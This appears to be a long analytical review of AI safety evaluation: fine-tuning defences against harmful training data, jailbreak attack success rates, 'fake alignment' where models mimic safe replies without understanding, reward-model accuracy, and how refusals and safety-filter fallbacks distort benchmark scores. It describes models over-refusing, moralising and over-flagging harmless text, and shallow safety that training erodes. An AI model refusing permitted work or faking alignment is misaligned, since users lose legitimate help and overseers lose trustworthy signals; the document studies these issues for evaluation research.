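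Liu and colleagues compared more defences on Llama 3 8B and found some much larger drops in accuracy. The cells again give the harmful score followed by accuracy.

| Defence | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 / 94.5 | 31.0 / 90.3 | 27.6 / 64.7 |
| Lisa | 18.7 / 95.0 | 22.7 / 91.0 | 14.8 / 69.5 |
| ConstrainedSFT | 29.3 / 87.8 | 29.2 / 84.1 | 17.6 / 67.6 |
| AsFT | 17.2 / 93.6 | 18.0 / 81.3 | 16.1 / 68.2 |
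| DSS | 18.9 / 95.1 | 16.9 / 89.2 | 16.8 / 57.1 |
| Surgery | 9.4 / 94.5 | 7.4 / 88.6 | 8.9 / 68.5 |

AsFT penalises weight changes that depart from the direction of the earlier safety training. On AGNEWS it lowered the harmful score by 13 points and accuracy by 9, but on GSM8K accuracy rose. DSS estimates the risk of each part of a training answer and makes the model learn less from the risky parts. It lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on GSM8K but by only 1.1 on AGNEWS. A defence's effect on accuracy therefore depends on the task, and a test on one dataset is a poor guide to how much accuracy a customer with a different task would lose.

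The starting model and the training method also matter. On arithmetic with Gemma 2 9B, Lisa lowered the harmful score from 32.1% to 13.0% in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments but raised it from 27.3% to 32.2% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Nguyen and colleagues did their own safety training and updated only a small set of added weights, while Liu and colleagues started from a finished chat model and updated all of its weights. It isn't clear which difference led to the opposite results.

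Most real customers presumably upload harmless data, so results on such data matter. When trained only on harmless arithmetic problems, AsFT scored 50.5% on GSM8K, about 17 points below ordinary training (67.2%), with practically the same harmful score (15.0% against 15.1%). But AsFT's accuracy rose to 68.2% when a tenth of the data was unsafe, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Lisa did better on the same harmless data, with an accuracy of 69.4% and a harmful score of 11.3%.

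### One-word labels and open-ended writing

SST2 accuracy barely changes when safety does. In Nguyen and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 9B, the harmful score ranged from 11.3% to 51.7% across four defences and an undefended model, while SST2 accuracy stayed between 94.0% and 94.5%, a difference of about four of the 872 reviews. In Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 3, the undefended model and the one with Surgery both labelled 824 reviews correctly, although their harmful scores were 34.2% and 9.4%.

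A sentiment test such as SST2 should not be expected to measure safety. Its more serious limitation is that it doesn't show whether a defended model is still useful, which providers need to know. SST2 accuracy measures only whether a model can output the right one of two words, so a model could lose the ability to write a coherent paragraph and keep its score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found roughly this problem in models trained on short answers, and their judge could not reliably score the incoherent replies.

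Neither paper's main results show how well a model writes after training on SST2. Nguyen and colleagues report AlpacaEval results only for different models, which they trained on AlpacaEval requests. Antibody's SST2 result, a harmful score of 1.5% and an accuracy of 93.6%, would also fit a model that refuses nearly every request except to classify film reviews. Running the 105 AlpacaEval prompts through the SST2 model would test this directly, and adding harmless requests that sound dangerous would measure over-refusal.

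A classification test can detect damage to the start of a reply. ConstrainedSFT lost 6.7 points on SST2 and 6.2 on AGNEWS but gained 2.9 on GSM8K. This fits a method that restricts the opening tokens, because the label is the whole reply in SST2 and AGNEWS, whereas a GSM8K solution can still reach the answer in later tokens.

The ranking of the defences also changes with the task. On SST2, Antibody had the lowest harmful score of the five conditions in the table, at 1.5%, followed by Booster and then Lisa. On AlpacaEval, Lisa had the lowest score at 11.4%, followed by Antibody at 24.2% and Booster at 36.9%. A provider who chose Antibody for its SST2 score might therefore find almost a quarter of answers harmful after a customer trained the model on everyday requests.

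The AlpacaEval figures come from a single run, and Nguyen and colleagues made more passes over that data than over the other datasets. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain Antibody's result, because its harmful score stayed below 10% after just as many passes in a separate test of training length. The difference is consistent with the idea that everyday requests resemble harmful ones more than film reviews do. Lisa and Booster also swap places between SST2 and GSM8K, where each score is an average of three runs, so the instability of the ranking doesn't depend entirely on the AlpacaEval run.

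The win rates are much less informative because they come from only 105 prompts. Antibody's 58.1% is 3.3 points below the undefended model's rate, a difference of between three and four answers.

### More training and lasting protection

The harmful score and accuracy both depend on how strongly the provider trains the model. Liu and colleagues repeated their arithmetic experiment with smaller and larger training steps. The table lists the harmful score first, then accuracy.

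| Size of training steps | No defence | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the usual size | 14.8 / 47.7 | 1.5 / 19.4 |
| Usual size | 27.6 / 64.7 | 8.9 / 68.5 |
| Ten times the usual size | 43.2 / 8.7 | 23.3 / 6.2 |

Without a defence, moving from small to usual steps raised accuracy by 17 points and the harmful score by 13, which is the trade-off a provider would worry about. With large steps, both scores got worse, so the model was just damaged. Surgery did not appear to reduce accuracy with usual steps, but it lowered accuracy by 28 points with small ones. A comparison at one setting can therefore make a defence look better than it is, particularly if its designers chose the setting. It would be fairer to tune the training separately for each defence and compare the best results.

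Adding training data can make the trade-off look even steeper. When Nguyen and colleagues increased the training set from 500 to 2,500 examples, Booster's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 13.3% to 19.9% and its harmful score from 1.6% to 44.5%. But a fifth of the data was unsafe at every size, so the number of unsafe examples also grew, from 100 to 500. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of learning more arithmetic from the effect of seeing more unsafe answers, which would have been possible if the added examples had all been harmless.

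Lasting protection matters most for models with public weights, because the developer cannot control later training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences, including Vaccine and Booster, on four such models. They trained each defended model on harmful examples under three settings and measured its harmfulness and general ability during training. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release.

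That total counts any increase, however small, so the size of the change is more informative. The average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.37. On Llama 3.1 8B, in the setting with the largest training steps, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some models became harmful only as they lost general ability. In those cases the defence partly worked, because the resulting model is less useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

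This test was much harsher than training on a customer's file of sentiment labels, so it does not predict the effects of ordinary task fine-tuning. It does show why a single harmful score, measured after a fixed amount of training, is weak evidence of lasting protection. Zloczower and colleagues instead plot harmfulness and general ability as training continues, so readers can tell whether a defence prevents the loss of safety or only delays it.

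### Six training objectives on the same tasks

Providers can also change the fine-tuning objective. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared six objectives while holding the tasks, models and main training settings fixed. The first three were SFT, DPO and ORPO, and the fourth added a KL penalty to training on the task. The fifth, conditional fine-tuning, puts a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour before each prompt so that the model can learn to link the behaviour to the marker. The sixth, inoculation prompting, adds an explicit request for some undesirable behaviour to some of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will show that behaviour only when asked.

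The tasks were school arithmetic, engineering questions with known answers, and free-text questions about law and cybersecurity. A language model judged the free-text answers against reference answers. The safety measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answered when the prompt used one of five known ways around safety training.

With little training, the objectives produced similar attack success rates. On arithmetic with Llama 3.1 8B, the rates diverged as training continued, and under one of the five attacks they rose fastest for SFT and DPO. After the longest training, inoculation prompting had an accuracy of 73.5% and an attack success rate of 9.3%, while ORPO had 60.0% and 8.7%. Few providers would accept losing 13.5 points of accuracy to lower the attack success rate by 0.6 points.

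The results are less clear when averaged over all amounts of training and all five attacks. The table shows attack success rates in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, with 95% margins of error from ±1.0 to ±1.9 percentage points.

| Objective | Arithmetic | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
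| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues write that SFT and DPO are consistently more vulnerable, especially on tasks with known answers. Their averages for arithmetic contradict this, since SFT had the second-lowest rate and the KL penalty had the highest. Both findings may be correct, because averaging over all amounts of training can hide a difference that appears only late, but the claim then holds at most for long training. On the open-ended tasks, the objectives differed by at most 1.2 points, less than the margin of error on any single figure, so the averages give no good reason to prefer one objective for free-text writing.

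The training data was also not exactly the same for every objective. DPO and ORPO received unsafe answers as examples of what to avoid, and SFT did not. ORPO's advantage on arithmetic may come partly from this extra safety information. DPO had the same information and still became more vulnerable with long training, which suggests that the objective itself has some effect. Giving every objective the same safety examples would show how large that effect is.

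Other unwanted changes did not rise and fall with the attack success rate. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked the models questions from a test of Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic traits, and measured how likely each model was to choose the answer that fits the trait. Long training on correct arithmetic solutions raised these probabilities for SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no significant change, even though the KL penalty had the highest average attack success rate on arithmetic. Scores on standard tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias mostly stayed the same, so a provider who ran only those tests would probably have missed these increases.

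## Recognising a safe or preferred answer versus writing one

The trait questions that Vennemeyer and colleagues used only require a model to choose between given answers. Evaluators can test safety similarly, by offering a refusal and a harmful reply to the same request and counting how often the model picks the refusal. For preference, they can check whether the model ranks two replies in the same order as people did. Both tests measure an open-ended quality as classification accuracy and need no judge. But users see the replies a chatbot writes, so this accuracy matters to them only if it predicts those replies.

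### Choosing the safe option

In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) noticed that models did worse on published multiple-choice safety tests (78.3% on average) than on open-ended ones (94.9%). The two kinds of test asked different questions, so the researchers wrote one set to use in both formats. Their percentages imply that it had 75 questions, 15 each on fairness, harm to individuals, legality, privacy and civic virtue.

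In the open-ended format, the model wrote a reply and GPT-4 judged whether it was harmful. On a sample of replies, GPT-4 agreed with human judges about 92% of the time. In the multiple-choice format, the model had to pick the better of two replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe replies, and the researchers obtained the unsafe ones with prompts that get around safety training. They also converted 100 science questions to both formats to check that the models could handle multiple choice. The table gives averages over 14 chat models.

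| | Written replies | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions answered correctly | 81.5% | 76.2% |
| Safety questions passed | 94.7% | 50.9% |

Some models also ranked differently in the two formats. Baichuan2-13B had a higher pass rate than Vicuna-33B on written answers (100% versus 85%) but a lower one on multiple choice (45% versus 57%).

Wang and colleagues conclude that many models have memorised the style of a safe reply without learning what makes a reply safe, which they call "fake alignment". To test this, they trained the two models with the lowest multiple-choice scores to write the safe options as answers to the open-ended questions. Both models then passed every open-ended question, but the training barely helped them pick safe answers in multiple choice, where one rose from 17% to 29% and the other fell from 11% to 7%.

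The experiment is good evidence that the two scores can differ, but part of the gap comes from the scoring method. A model passed a multiple-choice question only if it chose the safe reply in every order of the options. With two options and two orders, random guessing passes 25% of questions, and a model that always answers "A" passes none. Three of the 14 models scored below 25%, which is easier to explain by a tendency to choose one position than by a preference for harmful replies. The results on the science questions may not rule out this tendency, because the paper describes the scoring method only for the safety questions.

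The prompt also asked which reply was "better", not which was safer. Working instructions are in one sense a better answer to a question about picking locks than a refusal is. When the researchers had the models first judge whether each option was safe and then choose the safer one, Baichuan2-7B rose from 20% to 47% and Vicuna-7B from 25% to 51%. Because the new prompt both added the judging step and replaced "better" with "safer", it's unclear how much the change of wording contributed. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 96% to 84%. Its original score may have been high partly because it had written the safe options itself.

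"Fake alignment" is too strong a name for this result, because Baichuan2-13B gives a safe reply when someone asks it one of these questions, however it answers the multiple-choice version. Its safety may still be shallow, but testing that would take unusual open-ended requests.

Wang and colleagues also propose two combined measures. The consistency score is the share of questions on which a model gets the same result in both formats, and the consistent safety score is the share it passes in both. They fine-tuned five models on multiple-choice safety questions made from a different dataset, after which nearly all had consistent safety scores above 80%, and one model's score had risen by 69 points. The models' written replies were mostly safe already, so most of this gain must have come from the multiple-choice format they had trained on.

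### Six training recipes in both formats

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of training for safety and helpfulness together. Its own method, BFPO, sets a target for how strongly training should favour the more helpful of two replies. Up to a scaling constant, the target is 1 if only the more helpful reply is safe, 0.5 if both are safe, −0.5 if neither is, and −1 if only the less helpful reply is safe.

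They tested harmlessness in two formats. The "discriminative" tasks are classification tests of bias, ethics and toxicity, such as deciding whether a text is hateful. In the "generative" tasks, the model responds to harmful prompts and HarmBench's classifier judges the replies. The only helpfulness score is the win rate on AlpacaEval, although the abstract describes both formats for helpfulness too. All six models in the table started from Mistral 7B. Higher scores are better in every column.

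| Training | Harmlessness, discriminative | Harmlessness, generative | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, safety data only | 56.42 | 96.91 | 4.34 |
| BFPO, mixed data | 59.09 | 95.24 | 13.33 |
| IPO (a variant of DPO), mixed data | 58.41 | 89.76 | 13.15 |
| Reinforcement learning with several rewards, mixed data | 58.54 | 64.88 | 10.83 |
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 59.05 | 62.94 | 10.99 |
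| DPO, mixed data | 58.35 | 39.71 | 14.71 |

The model trained only on safety data wrote the safest replies but had the worst discriminative score. The model trained only on helpfulness data came second on the discriminative tasks, 0.04 points behind BFPO, but more than a third of its replies to harmful prompts were harmful. The six models' discriminative scores span less than 3 points, while their generative scores span 57, so an evaluator who saw only the discriminative scores would have thought the models were nearly identical.

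Zhang and colleagues also varied a setting in BFPO that lowers all four targets, so that training puts less weight on helpfulness and more on avoiding harm. As they raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, the generative score rose from 91.7 to 96.7, the discriminative score fell from 60.3 to 56.4 and the win rate fell from 14.1% to 7.2%. This steady pattern makes it less likely that the reversal in the table is noise. A plausible explanation is that heavy safety training makes a model follow instructions less well and refuse more, since refusing helps on the generative tasks but gets no credit on the discriminative ones.

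A second experiment used BFPO to make an existing chat model, Zephyr, safer with 1,500 harmful prompts. Zephyr's generative score rose from 62.9 to 88.8, while its discriminative score barely changed, from 59.05 to 59.02.

The paper ranks models by the average of the two scores, and this choice decides the winner. BFPO averages 77.2 and DPO trained on safety data averages 76.7, although the DPO model wrote safer replies. BFPO is still clearly the better recipe for most purposes, but because its win rate is three times as high, not because of its average.

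These results don't isolate the effect of format, because the topic changes with it. Knowing whether an act is immoral is different from declining to help with it, and WinoGrande, one of the bias tests, is largely a test of common-sense reasoning. For CrowS-Pairs, another bias test, the paper reports the percentage of stereotyped choices, so a higher figure is worse. It is unclear whether the researchers reversed this figure before averaging.

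### Equal knowledge scores, unequal advice

A model can be equally accurate for different groups of people and still give them different advice. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assigned four models personas, such as female, Hispanic or refugee, and gave them 1,800 MMLU questions on 18 subjects. They then compared accuracy between personas of the same kind, such as male and female. Only 5 of 720 comparisons were statistically significant, which could easily happen by chance, and only 2 remained so after correcting for the number of comparisons.

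Next, they had the user state a persona and ask what salary to request for a job in Denver. They covered five fields at junior and senior level and ran each prompt 30 times. This time 111 of 400 comparisons (28%) were significant, and in several of these the model suggested less for women than for men. The researchers also combined the traits that had drawn the highest suggestions into one persona and those that had drawn the lowest into another. In 35 of 40 tests, the "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee".

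The MMLU scores alone would not have shown this. But the models had to answer the salary test with only a dollar figure, so the two tests do not really compare choosing an answer with writing one. The persona also described the model in the MMLU test and the user in the salary test, which could explain the difference.

Another of their experiments suggests that a fixed set of answers was not the main obstacle. The user gave an answer to an MMLU question and asked whether it was correct, and the model could reply only "Yes" or "No". Wherever the sexes differed significantly, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, including wrong ones. A classification task can therefore reveal bias if the model has to make a decision about a person. The MMLU test, by contrast, measured whether a persona changes what the model knows, and there was little reason to expect it to.

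### When a multiple-choice safety test is enough

Multiple-choice safety tests are popular because they are cheap and objective. A script can score them, so they don't need a judge, whose instructions might shift the result by 20 points. Fixed options also allow scoring by log-likelihood. When Sorokovikova and colleagues compared scoring methods on Llama 3.1 8B, the MMLU scores had an average standard deviation of 0.013 by log-likelihood and 0.020 by generated answer.

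Tests that ask a model to choose an answer are enough when choosing is the model's job. A moderation tool labels posts, a judge model picks one of two replies, and some software agents select an action from a fixed list. Wang and colleagues give agents as a reason to test whether models make safe decisions. The test should use the labels or actions of the real system and ask for the safer option if safety is what matters. It should also report results separately for each order of the options, so that a tendency to answer "A" is not mistaken for a preference for harm.

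A developer might use a discriminative safety test to track many versions of one model during training. That works only if the score changes with the safety of the written replies, which the developer would have to check first. It did not in the Zephyr experiment, where the written replies became far safer but the discriminative score stayed the same.

A multiple-choice score, high or low, is not enough to show whether a chatbot is safe to talk to. Scoring a few hundred of its written replies with a good moderation classifier takes little more effort, and it measures what the chatbot writes, even if the classifier makes some mistakes.

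### Ranking two replies and writing a good one

Preference has its own version of the problem. For a prompt x with a preferred reply y₁ and a less preferred reply y₂, a model π ranks the pair correctly if

π(y₁ | x) ≥ π(y₂ | x)

and its ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly. Kim and colleagues measured preference gains this way when they tested their selected training pairs.

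Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most of the aligned models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets, even though DPO trains on such pairs and should raise ranking accuracy. On one dataset, four well-known chat models ranked only 40–42% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Length explains part of this, since people often preferred the longer reply and longer replies have lower total probabilities. When probabilities were adjusted for length, the same models reached 53–54%.

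Perfect training would do much better. If a share p of raters prefer y₁, and π₀ is the model before preference training, then the ideal result of RLHF or DPO satisfies

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = [ π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ] · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of raters prefer y₁, β is 0.1, and the starting model makes y₂ 20 times as likely as y₁. The last factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the ideal model would make y₁ about 2.9 times as likely as y₂. For the four chat models, this formula gives median ideal accuracies of 73% to 99%, depending on the model and on whether the probabilities are adjusted for length.

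Real training stops far short of this ideal, and the DPO loss hides the shortfall. Let c be log(π₀(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)), the starting model's lead for the worse reply. The loss on the pair is

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) ) + c ] )

where σ is the logistic function. The ranking is correct only once the logarithm inside the brackets reaches zero, which means that the loss must fall to −log σ(βc) or lower. In an invented example with β = 0.1 and c = 20, training goes as follows.

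| Stage | Log-probability lead of the worse reply | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 0.69 |
| Midway | 10 | 0.31 |
| Ranking becomes correct | 0 | 0.13 |

A lead of 20 is only 0.1 per token over 200 tokens. Midway through, the loss has more than halved, but the worse reply is still about 22,000 times as likely as the better one. DPO puts the most weight on pairs that its implied reward ranks in the wrong order. Because that reward measures change from the starting model, any shift towards y₁ corrects the reward's ranking long before y₁ becomes the more likely reply.

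Chen and colleagues ran DPO on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a public set of human preferences. When the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly at the start. Most of the fall in the loss came from pairs it already ranked correctly. GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B also rarely changed their rankings.

One study compared ranking accuracy with win rate, using 500 replies from the Pythia model and AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge. Early in training, the two rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. The same pattern appeared across nine versions of the model trained with more or less influence from the starting model's ranking. Ranking accuracy was therefore a fair guide to win rate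 only while the weights stayed close to their starting values. This part of the study used one small model, one dataset and prompts from the training data, so the scores could diverge at a quite different point with other models or data.

A model can recognise the better reply in a preference pair without writing good replies itself. It would almost never write either reply word for word, so their relative probability is a poor guide to what it does write. Training can widen the gap between their probabilities while lowering both, and the lost probability goes to other text, which may be worse.

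Using the model's own replies as training pairs does not fully solve this. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a small mathematical example with such pairs, in which one model has a better DPO loss than another (0.51 against 0.78) but a lower win rate against the original model (54% against 67%). It presents this as one case of a general mismatch between lowering DPO loss and raising win rate.

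### Whether an accurate reward model trains a better model

An evaluator uses a reward model as a classifier when checking which of several replies it scores highest. Developers care how often it picks the right one because the most accurate reward model seems the natural choice for training a language model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts covering six topics, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. On most of them, the reward model has to find the one correct reply among four, so guessing yields 25%. The best model scored 84.1%. Scores correlated strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, a nearly identical task in which a language model writes N replies and the reward model picks one. The scores were helpful but less reliable for reinforcement learning with PPO. Results could drop sharply when the reward model and the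 language model came from different model families, so Malik and colleagues advise against simply taking the top scorer.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. Suppose one reward model gives every good reply 0.51 and every bad one 0.50, while another gives them 1 and 0. Both are 100% accurate, but the first provides a very weak signal for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the variance of the rewards correlated strongly with how much the trained model improved, while accuracy alone sometimes did not. In one set of experiments, the average of the variance and the accuracy on the model's own replies had a correlation of 0.81 with improvement.

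In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much the models trained with them improved. Accuracy on prompts like those used in training predicted improvement much better. A developer would therefore learn more from a small test on their own training prompts than from a public ranking.

Some newer reward models write out reasons before giving a verdict, and they can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between these reward models' accuracy on one dataset and the performance of the models trained with them. A score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.95, and it did about as well on two other datasets. The correlation for accuracy was low partly because all the reward models scored between 73% and 76%, and such small differences can't predict much. The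 comparison also calls for caution because *R-Align* introduced the better-performing score itself. The same is true of *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which reports that its own benchmark predicts the quality of trained models better than rival benchmarks do.

Improving a reward model can still be worthwhile. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained language models with 4 billion parameters, using rewards from judges of the same size. They rated the resulting models on an Elo scale, which turns pairwise comparisons into a single number. When the judges gave only a verdict, the model trained with a task-trained judge peaked at 961, while the one trained with an off-the-shelf judge peaked at 476.

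Among judges that reasoned before judging, which one produced the better model depended on when training stopped. The trained judge's model peaked at a score of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the off-the-shelf judge's model scored 542. The researchers also compared versions of a reasoning judge from different points in its own training, and the most accurate version did not produce the strongest model.

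## How refusals and safety filters change accuracy scores

When a model's training or a separate safety filter causes refusals on a classification test, the accuracy score depends on how the evaluator counts those refusals. On one science test in 2026, that choice changed a leading model's score by almost 38 points.

### Three ways to count a refusal

Coverage is the share of test items that the model answers at all. An evaluator can count each refusal as an error, drop the refused items, or pass them to a fallback, which is a second model that answers in place of the first. Let C be the coverage, A the model's accuracy on the items it answers, and F the fallback's accuracy on the items the model refuses. When refusals count as errors,

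accuracy = C × A

because (answered / all) × (correct / answered) = correct / all. With a fallback,

accuracy = C × A + (1 − C) × F

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, a model refuses 200 and gets 640 of the other 800 right. A fallback model gets 120 of the refused items right.

| Rule | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as errors | 640 / 1,000 | 64% |
| Refusals dropped | 640 / 800 | 80% |
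| Refusals passed to the fallback | (640 + 120) / 1,000 | 76% |

Counting refusals as errors shows how often someone who needs an answer gets a correct one. The fallback score describes a product that combines two models. Dropping the refused items comes closest to measuring the model's knowledge, but only if those items are about as hard as the rest. Often they are not, because models tend to refuse by topic. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a study of how language models edit social media posts, dropped every text that a model refused to edit. The refused texts all contained hate speech, so the results mostly describe milder posts.

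An evaluator may not notice refusals. A refused item typically scores zero and looks the same as a genuine failure, according to *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Inspect can raise an error when a model refuses, or retry the request on a fallback model and log which model answered. When the fallback answers, the log does not include the reason for the original refusal, so an evaluator who wants to know which topics trigger a filter needs a run without a fallback.

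### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which was not available to the public, plus classifiers that screen requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI development. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who used the API got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback. These refusals don't measure what the model knows, because the classifiers are separate from it.

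Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran its benchmarks with the fallback on. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and ranked second. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank to 94th.

If both figures come from the same runs, Fable 5 refused between 37.62% and 44.44% of the questions. It answered 55.56% correctly by itself, so it refused at most the other 44.44%. The fallback added 37.62 percentage points, all from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 refused at least that share. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was between 89% (55.56 / 62.38) and 100%, which means its low score reflects refusals rather than poor knowledge of science.

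The Vals Index barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the higher figure as 75.15% and reports that the fallback mainly affected four tests, including GPQA. That page doesn't list the scores with refusals counted as failures, so those scores come from The Batch's account. An index of many tests can hide a problem that makes a model nearly useless in one field, so a biologist choosing a model in June would have learned very little from the 0.22-point drop.

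Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent evaluator, published a single blended score for each test along with the share of tasks that went to the fallback.

| Evaluator and test | With fallback | Refusals as failures | Share that fell back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62–44.44% (calculated) |
| Vals AI, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | Not given |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | 64.9 | Not given | About 8% |
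| Artificial Analysis, Humanity's Last Exam | 53% | 44–53% (calculated) | 9% |

Readers can use the blended score and the fallback rate to calculate a range for the score with refusals counted as failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, removing the fallback's answers can lower the score by at most 9 points. Opus 4.8 scored a little under 46% on the whole test. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the diverted questions, Fable 5 would score about 49% without the fallback's answers and would still be ahead of Opus 4.8. The fallback rate varied by test, and Artificial Analysis reported a rate of only 2% on GDPval-AA, a set of office and professional tasks. Publishing both scores, as Vals AI did, is more informative because readers don't have to guess how well the fallback performed.

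In the extreme case, the blended score measures only the fallback model. All of Fable 5's tasks on ProgramBench, a coding test, fell back to Opus 4.8. A Fable 5 score with fallback would therefore be another Opus 4.8 score, and counting refusals as failures would make it zero. The unfiltered Mythos 5 scored 84–93% on that test, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz.

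Evaluators using Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, dropped items more fairly by comparing all models only on the tasks that Fable 5 had run without the fallback. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Because every model was scored on the same tasks, Fable 5 couldn't gain an advantage by refusing hard ones. Its pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the fallback stepped in and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the fallback affected about 15% of tasks, but The Batch gives a refusal rate of about 35%, so the two rates probably measure different things.

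### After the filter changed

A filter can change without any change to the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests across its products. Fable 5 could now answer more everyday health questions and help students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then the newer Opus 5. An accuracy score from June that counted refusals as failures therefore does not describe the updated product, even though the model has the same name.

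The 85% figure applies to Anthropic's customers, whose questions differ from those in benchmarks. LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, tested the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, on its own biology benchmarks when the model came out on 1 September. The model answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one drug research benchmark. On another, it refused 49.3% of the time with one harness (the software that lets a model run commands and read files) and 16.8% with a different one. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands. The model can thus answer or refuse the same question depending on the harness and on what data it opens while working.

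Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores under both rules. The fallbacks were Opus 5 and Opus 4.8.

| Test | With fallback | Fallback-assisted tasks as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On SRE Bench, a fallback helped with 195 of 262 tasks, so coverage was 67/262, or 25.6%. The percentages correspond to 60 successes, 28 of them without help. The score is 23% if all successes count, 42% (28/67) if assisted tasks are excluded, and 11% if assisted tasks count as failures. The last is the 10.69% in the table, which equals coverage multiplied by accuracy on the unassisted tasks. None of these scores is a clean measure of ability, because the unassisted tasks may have been easier and Fable 5.1 may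 have done most of the work on some of the assisted tasks counted as failures.

Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a blended score of 66 and reported that fallbacks produced about 4% of its output tokens. June's figure of 8% was a share of tasks, so the two figures don't show that the fallback rate halved. One short fallback reply in a long task counts as a whole affected task but adds very few tokens. The score of 66 also can't be compared with June's 64.9, because Artificial Analysis now scores the original Fable 5 at 62.

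### Labelling hateful text

Moderation is a classification task that requires a model to read the kind of text that safety training teaches it to avoid. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) tested GPT-5 on detecting hate speech in posts that combined text and images. The model refused 261 items, or 22.16%. Counting refusals as errors limits its accuracy to 77.84%, even if it classified every other post correctly.

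The researchers' own method, ARCADE, has models argue about whether a post is hateful. It cut refusals to 77, or 6.54%. They suggest that the debate changes the task from producing text about hate to judging a case. That is plausible, but the drop in refusals complicates any comparison of accuracy. If refusals count as errors, up to 15.6 points of an improvement could come from answering more often rather than recognising hate better. Reporting coverage alongside accuracy would separate the two effects.

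Some refusals are only partial. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language, and counted a reply as a refusal even if the model completed the rewrite but added moralising comments. This rule may be sensible for a rewriting tool, because the user has to delete the comments. It would understate coverage in a labelling task, where a reply with a clear label and an unwanted warning is still an answer.

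A model that answers every item can still be overcautious in its labels. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B had much higher recall than precision on two sets of implicit hate speech, because they marked many harmless statements as hateful. Mentions of sensitive groups or topics seemed to cause the mistakes. GPT-3.5 did not show this pattern, and none of the models showed it on a third dataset. These models are old, and a comparison of three different models can't establish that safety training was responsible. Whatever the cause, a model like this would have perfect coverage, so an evaluator would have to check precision for each class to find the problem.

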